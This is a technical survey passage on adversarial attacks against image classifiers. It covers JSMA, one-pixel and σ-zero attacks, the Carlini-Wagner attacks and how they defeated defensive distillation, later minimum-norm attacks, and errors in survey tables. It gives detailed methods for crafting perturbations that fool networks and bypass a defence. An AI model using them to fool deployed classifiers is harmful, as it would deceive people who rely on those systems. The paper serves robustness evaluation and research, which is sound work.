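The paper concludes that people can't perceive the perturbations, but the questions tested only whether people could still read the digits. A person can read a 3 covered in bright specks and still notice the specks. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reproduce JSMA images with about 4% of the pixels changed and say that the changes can be obvious to the human eye.

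### Too many pairs on ImageNet

The pair search makes JSMA impractical for large images. Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet network takes 299 × 299 colour images, which have 268,203 values each, so checking every pair would take roughly 70 billion operations at each step. They tried scoring single values instead, but the success rate fell so sharply that they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

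Unlike JSMA, which adds pixels to the set it changes, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel available and removes those that matter least. It changes fewer pixels than JSMA but runs more slowly. On CIFAR-10, Combey and colleagues found their JSMA variants more than 50 times faster than the L0 attack.

### Attacks with one pixel and no gradient

Su and colleagues limited the attack to a single changed pixel. Their attack needs only score-based access, meaning the class probabilities. It uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them. Each candidate consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 new ones in each round. A new candidate replaces its parent only if it works better. With up to 100 rounds, an attack can take about 40,000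 queries.

"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" reports that altering one pixel changed the label of 22.6% to 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the network. Its better-known figures of 63.5% to 72.9% come from the version of the test set on the competition site Kaggle, in which many images are blurred, rotated or already contain bad pixels. On ImageNet, altering one pixel changed the label AlexNet gave to 16.04% of the images.

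Changing a few more pixels fools the network much more often. In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) ran a similar attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images and fooled a ResNet on 24% of them with one pixel, 70% with three and 79% with ten.

### σ-zero, a smooth version of the count

σ-zero goes back to gradients by replacing the L0 norm with a smooth approximation:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

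A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes about 0.09. The function has a slope, so gradient descent can reduce it along with the classification loss. On its own, the function leaves tiny changes in every value, so after each step the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

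σ-zero is an untargeted white-box attack, and it counts the three colour values of a pixel separately. With 1,000 iterations, the median number of changed values was 9 and 16 on two defended MNIST networks and between 11 and 32 on four defended CIFAR-10 networks. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 it was 5, at 1.2 seconds per image. The closest competitor needed 7 values and almost four minutes.

### When the gradient misjudges a full pixel change

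JSMA assumes that the slope at a pixel's current value predicts the effect of moving the pixel all the way to its limit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests this assumption on modern networks by comparing the predicted change in the margin with the actual change. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The sign of the gradient was more useful, since it often correctly showed whether to raise or lower a colour value.

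The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient only to suggest changes. It starts by changing k random pixels, where k is the budget, then swaps some of them for others, favouring pixels that the gradient ranks highly. It runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if the true class's margin over the highest-scoring other class has fallen. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images withstood the attack. JSMA also keeps every change it makes, which probably weakens it too.

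The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. GreedyPixel is the closest to JSMA because it changes pixels one at a time in an order set by the gradient, though it computes that order only once. Sparse-RS swaps pixels at random without using gradients. Sparse-AutoAttack, the usual standard for this kind of test, combines Sparse-RS with two gradient attacks and succeeds on an image if any of the three does.

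| Network | Pixels allowed | GreedyPixel | σ-zero | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended ResNet-18 | 5 | 61.1 | 26.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against L∞ attacks | 20 | 49.3 | 23.3 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 42.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
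| ImageNet, XCiT trained against L∞ attacks | 50 | 58.6 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

σ-zero does much worse on CIFAR-10 here than in its original paper, where it beat the fixed-budget attacks, Sparse-RS among them, in 17 of 18 comparisons. The two tests measured different things. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values and gave most attacks 1,000 iterations, whereas the 2026 comparison counts whole pixels and allows 10,000.

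## The Carlini and Wagner attacks in three norms

Carlini and Wagner kept the goal of the L-BFGS attack but replaced its loss, optimiser and way of keeping pixels in range. They built one attack for each of the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. All three are targeted minimum-norm attacks that need white-box access. Their immediate purpose was to test defensive distillation, which seemed to stop every earlier attack.

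### A logit margin in place of the loss

The L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖_2² + c·f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the target class t is from winning:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t, −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls below the largest other logit, and it is zero once the target's logit is at least as large. After that, f doesn't push the image further into the target class, so the optimiser can reduce the perturbation's norm.

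On the four-pixel image, f for target B starts as 1.2 − 4δ_1, where δ_1 is the change to pixel 1. Minimising δ_1² + c(1.2 − 4δ_1) gives δ_1 = 2c, which reaches B's boundary at c = 0.15. For target C, the same calculation gives an increase of c in every pixel, which reaches C's boundary at c = 0.20.

| c | Target B: rise in pixel 1 | Label | Target C: rise in every pixel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
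| 0.10 | 0.20 | A | 0.10 | A |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | B | 0.15 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | B | 0.20 | C |
| 1 | 0.30 | B | 0.20 | C |

The attack counts a tie as a success. Its perturbations have lengths of 0.30 and 0.40, which are the true minimum distances. L-BFGS, with its cross-entropy loss, found longer perturbations of 0.307 and 0.419.

The constant κ sets the margin by which the target's score must exceed the highest other score. With κ = 0.4 and target B, the attack needs a margin of 0.4 instead of a tie, so pixel 1 has to rise by 0.4. B's margin over A can reach at most 0.8, when pixel 1 is at its maximum. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they want the smallest perturbation and raise it when they want adversarial examples that also fool other networks.

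### Searching for c

Here c multiplies the classification term, so the best choice is the smallest value for which the attack succeeds. Any larger value would work equally well on the four-pixel classifier, but on a deep network the result depends on the optimiser's path. With a large c, the first steps mainly reduce f and largely ignore distance, so the search can settle in a poor local minimum. On an MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer.

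Carlini and Wagner find c by a modified binary search. They compared the smallest c that works with the best c for each image, and the smallest gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. The search takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of c per attack and ran 10,000 iterations for each. To avoid local minima, the attack can also start from several random points near the original image.

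The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that gives each variable its own step size based on recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Adam has no built-in way to respect pixel limits, which L-BFGS-B did. The attack gets round this by optimising a new variable w for each pixel:

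x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and raising it to 0.8 means moving w to about 0.69. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so the code stretches the range very slightly. Pixels near their limits change more slowly with w. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.5 by half that change, but a pixel at 0.99 by only about 2% of it.

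Carlini and Wagner tried two alternatives to the tanh formula. One clips the image after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. The other clips the image only inside f, so a pixel far outside the allowed range has a zero gradient and may never return to it. With the logit margin and random targets on MNIST, the average distances were 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside f. The tanh formula had no advantage over clipping after each step in this test.

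Rounding the pixels to the whole numbers that an image file stores can undo a very small perturbation. When it does, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the label is wrong again, and this repair never failed.

### Seven objectives compared

The logit margin performed best in a comparison of seven candidates for f. The table gives the MNIST results with random targets and the tanh variable. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of max(z, 0).

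| Objective | Mean L2 distance when successful | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Margin between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |
| Softplus of the margin between probabilities | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 4.03 | 55% |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
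| Softplus of the logit margin | 3.53 | 100% |

The exact form of the fifth objective is unclear, because the printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that can't be positive. Cross-entropy, which Carlini and Wagner call the worst performer, produced the longest perturbations, about 25% longer than the logit margin's. But it always succeeded, while three objectives based on probabilities failed about half the time. The averages for those three look short partly because they leave out the failures.

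The paper's explanation starts with the target's logit, which rises almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary. With two classes and the target 20 behind in logits, the slope of its probability with respect to the margin is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.25 at the boundary. No single c suits both places, because c must be enormous for the gain from the first step to outweigh the distance it adds, and a c that large makes the distance term negligible once the curve steepens. For the objective based on 0.5 minus the target's probability, the average c was about a million.

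Carlini and Wagner extend this argument to cross-entropy, but it applies only to the cross-entropy of the true class, −log F(x)_y, which is almost flat while the network is nearly certain. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) note in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that this loss can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack, which makes it hard to choose a step size. L-BFGS uses the cross-entropy of the target class, −log F(x)_t, where the logarithm cancels the flatness. With two classes, the slope of this loss has size 1 − F(x)_t, which is close to 1 at the start and 0.5 at the boundary. Its weakness, as seen with the four-pixel classifier, is that it keeps falling after the label has changed.

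### The L0 attack removes pixels

The L0 norm gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so Carlini and Wagner use their L2 attack to decide which pixels to leave alone. The search starts with every pixel available:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels still in the set.
2. Compute the gradient g of f at the adversarial image.
3. Estimate each pixel's contribution as the size of g_i·δ_i, its gradient times its change.
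4. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and remove it from the set.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last image that worked.

For target C on the four-pixel image, the L2 attack raises all four pixels by 0.2. They contribute equally, so the L0 attack can remove any of them. If it removes pixel 1, the other three have to rise by about 0.27 each. After another removal, the last two have to rise by 0.4 each. A single pixel can rise by at most 0.5, which isn't enough, so the attack stops at two pixels. JSMA also needed two but pushed both to their maximum.

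Ignoring the gradient in step 3 and removing the pixel with the smallest change left 1.5 times as many altered pixels. Each L2 run starts from the previous solution, which keeps the computation for the repeated searches manageable. If a run fails, the attack doubles c and tries again before giving up.

### The L∞ attack lowers a ceiling

The L∞ norm does have a gradient, but only for the pixel with the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent reduces the first change and lets the second grow. On the next step the roles reverse, and the search can alternate between the two pixels indefinitely.

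The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. The paper's formula omits the absolute value, so as written it would not penalise darkened pixels.

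For target C on the four-pixel image, the smallest possible L∞ distance is 0.2. After 15 reductions, τ is about 0.206, which the attack can still meet. The next value, 0.185, is below the minimum, so the result lies between 0.2 and 0.206. Because τ shrinks in steps of 10%, the final threshold can exceed the true minimum by up to about 11% even if every search is perfect.

Another solution is to smooth the norm. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, replace the maximum with a weighted average of the |δ_i|, using weights exp(α|δ_i|) that favour the largest. For δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0) and α = 50, this gives 0.1997 instead of 0.2, and both largest changes now affect the gradient.

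### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner tested each attack on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives mean distances for targets drawn at random from the wrong classes. The success rate was 100% unless the table shows otherwise, and the means exclude failures. For FGSM and the basic iterative method, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

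| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | New L0 attack | 16 | 13 |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA-Z | 56 | 58 |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA-F | 45 | 110 |
| L2 | New L2 attack | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| L∞ | New L∞ attack | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| L∞ | Basic iterative method | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The L2 distance of 1.76 on MNIST is about half the 3.47 in the comparison of objectives, although both tests use the logit margin and random targets. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so distances from the two tests shouldn't be compared.

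The improvement is largest in L0, where the new attack changes about a third as many MNIST pixels as JSMA. In L∞, the new attack is far better than FGSM but only slightly better than the basic iterative method. The basic iterative method did better on CIFAR-10 when each attack could use the easiest target, with a distortion of 0.0078 against 0.0092, so the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "never worse" is not quite right.

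DeepFool can't be targeted at a chosen class, so the fair comparison uses the new L2 attack's results for the easiest target class for each image. The L2 attack's mean L2 distortion was 1.36 on MNIST, against 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, against 0.85. Rony and colleagues later found a much smaller gap on a similar CIFAR-10 network, with 0.154 for the L2 attack and 0.180 for the Foolbox version of DeepFool. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, and Cinà and colleagues have since shown that implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in published attack code.

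The Carlini and Wagner L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long to run as an optimised JSMA. The L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier attacks, though only about 10 times as long as the basic iterative method. None of the three needed more than a few minutes per image.

The attacks could also turn a completely black image into one that the network classified as any chosen digit. JSMA had done this earlier, and some of its images looked like the chosen digit. None of the images from the Carlini and Wagner attacks did, because a more efficient attack adds only what is needed for that classification.

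### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing a large network into a smaller one. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

F(x)_i = exp(Z(x)_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Z(x)_j / T)

A higher T makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
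2. Record its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Set T back to 1 when using the second network.

The researchers hoped that the probabilities would teach the second network a smoother function. They tested it with JSMA, making 900 attempts per network and altering at most 112 values in each. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

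With distillation, the average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without it. Papernot and colleagues supported the idea that distillation makes the network smoother with a derivation showing that a higher temperature shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities. But the derivation holds the logits fixed, while training changes them.

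The four-pixel classifier's logits of 0, −1.2 and −1.6 give A a probability of 0.665 at T = 1. A network trained at T = 100 needs logits of 0, −120 and −160 to produce the same probabilities. When the temperature returns to 1, B's probability falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The computer rounds it to zero, and the gradients of the probabilities become zero too. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change their order for any image, so every image keeps its label and the closest B image is still 0.30 away.

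Carlini and Wagner measured this growth on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the gradient is zero, L-BFGS stops where it started and JSMA-F can't rank the pixels. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* therefore describes defensive distillation as a case of gradient masking.

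Rounding doesn't explain every reported failure. Carlini and Wagner say that DeepFool fails because the gradients of the probabilities vanish, but this can't affect a version that uses logits, because its steps don't depend on the scale of the logits. If their own version used probabilities, that might also explain its poor CIFAR-10 result. They say JSMA-Z fails because it gives too much weight to irrelevant classes and larger logits make this worse. Yet multiplying all the logits by one constant doesn't change how JSMA-Z ranks pixels, so the distilled network must have differed in some other way. The unchanged ranking may be why Wiyatno and Xu found that their logit version still worked.

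FGSM was the most puzzling case because dividing the logits by T before the softmax should restore its gradients, yet defensive distillation still stopped it, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a simple targeted gradient sign method gets past distillation, so breaking the defence didn't require an attack as elaborate as Carlini and Wagner's.

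### How the defence failed

The first published attack to break defensive distillation was JSMA with a small fix. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T, differentiated the resulting probabilities and changed one pixel at a time. On a distilled network, the attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and altered 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

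The three new attacks needed no repair. On the scaled-up four-pixel classifier, the smallest working c simply falls from 0.15 to 0.0015 for B and from 0.20 to 0.002 for C, and the search for c takes care of that. On real distilled networks all three attacks succeeded on every image. These are the mean distances for random targets:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
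|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation adds almost no robustness is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. The perturbations were still very small, so the defence didn't prevent attacks, though it may have made them slightly harder. Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and L2 distance (−0.05). JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as temperature rose over the same range.

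Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They ran the L2 attack on an ordinary MNIST network and gave the resulting images to a distilled one. With κ = 0, the images often fail to fool the second network, as minimum-norm images tend to. Raising κ pushes the images further past the first network's decision boundary, and at κ = 40 almost all of them fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough.

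### Faster minimum-norm attacks

The search for c became the main target for improvement. Rony and colleagues found that the best value for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so an attack can't just fix it in advance. Their Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) has no such constant. It repeats three operations:

1. Take a step of set length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
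2. Reduce the allowed L2 norm by 5% if the current image already fools the network, and otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly that norm and clip the pixels.

Near the boundary, the perturbation's norm alternates between slightly too large and slightly too small. Each increase and decrease together shorten it by 0.25%. In untargeted attacks on MNIST, DDN reached a mean L2 distance of 1.46 after 100 gradient computations, while the Carlini and Wagner attack reached 1.40 after 54,007. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under 10 minutes and reached a mean distance of 0.38, with a success rate of 99.6%. The Carlini and Wagner attack took over 35 hours and reached a mean of 0.47.

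*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Brendel and Bethge attack, which reverses the direction of the search. It starts from an image that the network already assigns to another class, moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary, and then follows the boundary to the closest point. At each step it estimates the boundary's direction from the gradient of the logit margin. It then picks the move that brings the image closest to the original while staying on the boundary and within the pixel limits and a maximum step length.

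On the four-pixel classifier, the attack could start from (1, 0, 0, 0), which is labelled B. It then moves in a straight line towards the grey image and meets the boundary at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), a distance of 0.6 from the grey image. The boundary depends only on pixel 1, so the attack can return the other three pixels to 0.5 and halve the distance to 0.3.

This approach helps most when the gradients near the original image are uninformative. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the new attack's median L2 distance was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for the 2016 attack. On a distilled MNIST network the three attacks performed almost equally, with medians of 1.07, 1.07 and 1.09. The new attack usually came close to its final result within 10 to 20 queries, while the 2016 attack often needed several hundred. The new attack was also less sensitive to its settings.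 A learning rate ten times too high or too low worsened the 2016 attack's results by almost 50%.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* introduced FMN, which extends DDN's approach to the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms. FMN replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin and estimates its first norm limit as DeepFool would. It shortens perturbations that exceed the limit but doesn't stretch those below it, because always rescaling to the limit, as DDN does, works badly in sparse norms. The table gives median L2 distances for untargeted attacks, with settings tuned for each image. The numbers in brackets are the queries each attack needed to get within 10% of its result at 1,000 queries.

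| Network | 2016 L2 attack | DDN | Brendel and Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 (110) | 1.46 (12) | 1.43 (20) | 1.41 (16) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 4.22 (799) | 1.71 (136) | 1.34 (24) | 1.23 (94) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.67 (67) | 0.64 (13) | 0.63 (22) | 0.61 (28) |

The limit of 1,000 queries puts the 2016 attack at a disadvantage. When Rony and colleagues ran it for its usual tens of thousands of iterations on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, they measured a median of 2.11, half the 4.22 in the table but still well above FMN's 1.23. On undefended MNIST networks, extra computation closes the gap completely. Carlini and Wagner's averages for the easiest target were 1.36 in L2 and 0.13 in L∞, and FMN's medians were 1.41 and 0.134. The newer attacks therefore save much time on ordinary networks, but they find much closer adversarial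 examples mainly on some defended ones.

No single successor is best on every network, so recent evaluations combine them. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries, because more would rarely improve their results. In L2, an ensemble with 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In L∞, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10 of the 13.

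## Datasets, summary tables and tests on the same models

The five founding attacks come from papers that used different datasets, networks and measures. All five need white-box access, so instead of an access column, the table has a column for the gradient that each attack computes.

| Attack | Norm | Goal | Gradient it computes | Datasets | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | L2 | Chosen class | Loss for the target class | MNIST, ImageNet, YouTube frames | Linear and fully connected networks, an autoencoder classifier, AlexNet, QuocNet |
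| FGSM | L∞ | Any wrong class | Loss for the correct class | MNIST, CIFAR-10, an ImageNet demonstration | Softmax, maxout and RBF networks, GoogLeNet |
| DeepFool | L2, with formulas for other norms | Any wrong class | Margin of each rival class | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | LeNet, a fully connected network, Network in Network, CaffeNet, GoogLeNet |
| JSMA | L0 | Chosen class | Logit of every class | MNIST | LeNet |
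| Carlini and Wagner | L0, L2, L∞ | Chosen class | Margin between logits | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Two small convolutional networks, their distilled versions, Inception v3 |

The amount of evidence behind the ImageNet entries varies widely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured distances on the validation images, and Carlini and Wagner measured them on 1,000 images that their network had classified correctly. For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues give one average over 64 examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues show a single picture. Papernot and colleagues tested only MNIST but saw "no reason to believe that our method will not perform well" on larger networks. Their method, JSMA, later proved too slow for ImageNet because it searches over pairs of pixels.

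### Errors in survey tables

Survey tables reduce all this to a word or two per attack, and several of those words are wrong. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, and Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, both tabulate the five attacks, as does *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. These are their entries for goal and norm:

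| Attack | Original paper | Huang and colleagues | *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Targeted, L2 | Untargeted, L2 | Targeted, L∞ | Targeted, L2 |
| FGSM | Untargeted, L∞ | Untargeted, L∞ | Targeted, L∞ | Untargeted, "element-wise" |
| DeepFool | Untargeted, L2 and others | Both, Lp for 1 ≤ p < ∞ | Untargeted, L2 and L∞ | Untargeted, L2 and L∞ |
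| JSMA | Targeted, L0 | Both, L0 | Targeted, L0 | Targeted, L2 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Targeted, all three | Both, all three | Targeted, all three | Targeted, all three |

Yuan and colleagues give the correct goal for all five attacks, while Huang and colleagues do so only for FGSM. Huang and colleagues call L-BFGS "untargeted", but their own description of the attack includes a target label.

Later work may explain some of the "both" entries. Huang and colleagues describe JSMA as stopping when it causes a misclassification, whereas the original algorithm continues if the wrong label isn't the target. Wiyatno and Xu published an untargeted version of JSMA in 2018. The targeted variants of DeepFool described earlier date from 2020 or later. Huang and colleagues last revised their survey in 2020, and their description of DeepFool doesn't mention a target, so the "both" entry for DeepFool looks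 like a mistake.

The Carlini and Wagner entry is more understandable. Carlini and Wagner state that they do not consider untargeted attacks, yet their table of ImageNet results has a column headed "Untargeted". They explain that they approximated the easiest case by trying 100 randomly drawn target classes. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every class and taking the closest result.

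*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* labels FGSM "targeted", probably because it describes the original method alongside Kurakin and colleagues' one-step variant, which targets the least likely class. The next row of its table combines the basic iterative method with its least-likely-class version and labels both "non targeted", though the second is targeted.

The same survey lists the wrong norm for L-BFGS, although the equation in its text uses L2. It also lists L-BFGS as a "one shot" method, which it defines as a single-step computation, but the attack runs a full optimisation for each value of c. Yuan and colleagues list JSMA under L2, possibly by accident, since its reference number falls inside a range of consecutive numbers. They also list FGSM as having no limit on its perturbation, although ε limits it.

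Huang and colleagues say that the Carlini and Wagner attacks need "Logits" and that the other four need "Model Parameters". The Carlini and Wagner loss does use logits, but the attacks also need the gradients of those logits. An attacker who could only read the outputs would have to estimate the gradients, as a later attack called ZOO does. Huang and colleagues are also inconsistent about DeepFool, because they list it as needing the parameters but list universal perturbations, which are made by running DeepFool over many images, as needing only logits.

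Huang and colleagues list the datasets used for five attacks, but none of their entries fully matches the paper that introduced the attack. They omit ImageNet for all four attacks whose papers used it. For L-BFGS they list only MNIST, perhaps because the tables of error rates in the L-BFGS paper cover no other dataset. They list CIFAR-10 for JSMA, although the original JSMA paper didn't use it. Papernot and colleagues did run JSMA on CIFAR-10 soon afterwards, to test defensive distillation.

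Yuan and colleagues are more accurate. They omit FGSM from the attacks tested on CIFAR-10 and L-BFGS from those tested on AlexNet, but otherwise assign the five attacks to the right datasets. They describe ImageNet as 14,197,122 images in 1,000 classes, which combines the size of the full collection with the number of classes in the contest data.

An error in a formula can do more damage than a wrong label, because a reader may implement it. Yuan and colleagues describe Z in the Carlini and Wagner loss as the softmax, but it stands for the logits. A reader who implemented their description would be using one of the objectives that failed about half the time in the original comparison.

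Their formula for the L2 attack also leaves out the original image, x. The first term should be the squared length of the perturbation, ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x. Without the "− x", the attack minimises the length of the new image and so tends to produce dark pictures. With target B on the four-pixel classifier and a large enough c, it would end at (0.8, 0, 0, 0). That image is on B's boundary but 0.92 away from the grey original, while the closest image on that boundary is only 0.30 away.

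### Why the papers' own figures can't be compared

Going back to the original papers fixes the labels, but their results still can't go side by side. All five papers report results on MNIST:

| Attack | Network | Images | Published result | When the attack stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Two layers of 100 units | Training set | Root mean square change of 0.058 per pixel | When accuracy reaches 0% |
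| FGSM | Maxout | Test set | 89.4% error at ε = 0.25 | After one step |
| DeepFool | LeNet | Test set | Perturbation 0.20 times as long as the image | When the label first changes |
| JSMA | LeNet | Training, validation and test images | 97.10% success, 4.02% of pixels changed | At the target class or 112 pixels |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Small convolutional network | First 1,000 test images | L2 distance of 1.76 | When the search for c ends, however large the change |

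Converting the units would remove only one of the differences. The choice of network alone can change a result by almost a factor of two, as it did for DeepFool on its two MNIST networks.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner used a network with 80% test accuracy, when the best networks reached about 95%. It had badly overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images. They kept it because the distillation paper had used the same design. That was reasonable for testing that defence, but it means their CIFAR-10 distances were measured on a network that was already weak.

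Papers also define success differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count DeepFool as successful when it changes the network's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of the unaltered ImageNet images. On those images, DeepFool still has to change the wrong label, and the new label may be the correct one. A test based on the true label would record a distance of zero for them. If these images need about the same change as the others, using the true label would lower CaffeNet's average relative distance from 0.0027 to about 0.0015 with the same attack and network.

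Stopping rules affect average distortion as well as success rates. Papernot and colleagues limited JSMA to 112 pixels, and its successful attacks changed about 32 on average. Carlini and Wagner set no limit and found an average of 56 for JSMA-Z with random targets. The different networks may explain part of the gap, but the limit also excludes the attacks that need the most pixels from the average. For the hardest target of each image, Carlini and Wagner's mean was 180 pixels, well above the limit at which the original experiment recorded a failure.

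### An early test on shared networks

Carlini and Wagner avoided many of these problems by running several attacks on the same networks and images. Their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results appeared earlier. On ImageNet, they attacked Inception v3 and obtained these mean distances, with success rates in brackets where they were below 100%:

| Norm | Attack | Easiest target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
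| L0 (pixels) | Carlini and Wagner | 48 | 410 |
| L0 (pixels) | JSMA | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 0.91 | – |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) |
| L∞ | Basic iterative method | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) |

With the easiest target, the three L∞ attacks all need a change of 0.004, about one step in an 8-bit pixel value, so this test can't show which is best. With random targets, FGSM reaches the chosen class for only 2% of images. The basic iterative method nearly always reaches it but needs a larger change than the new attack.

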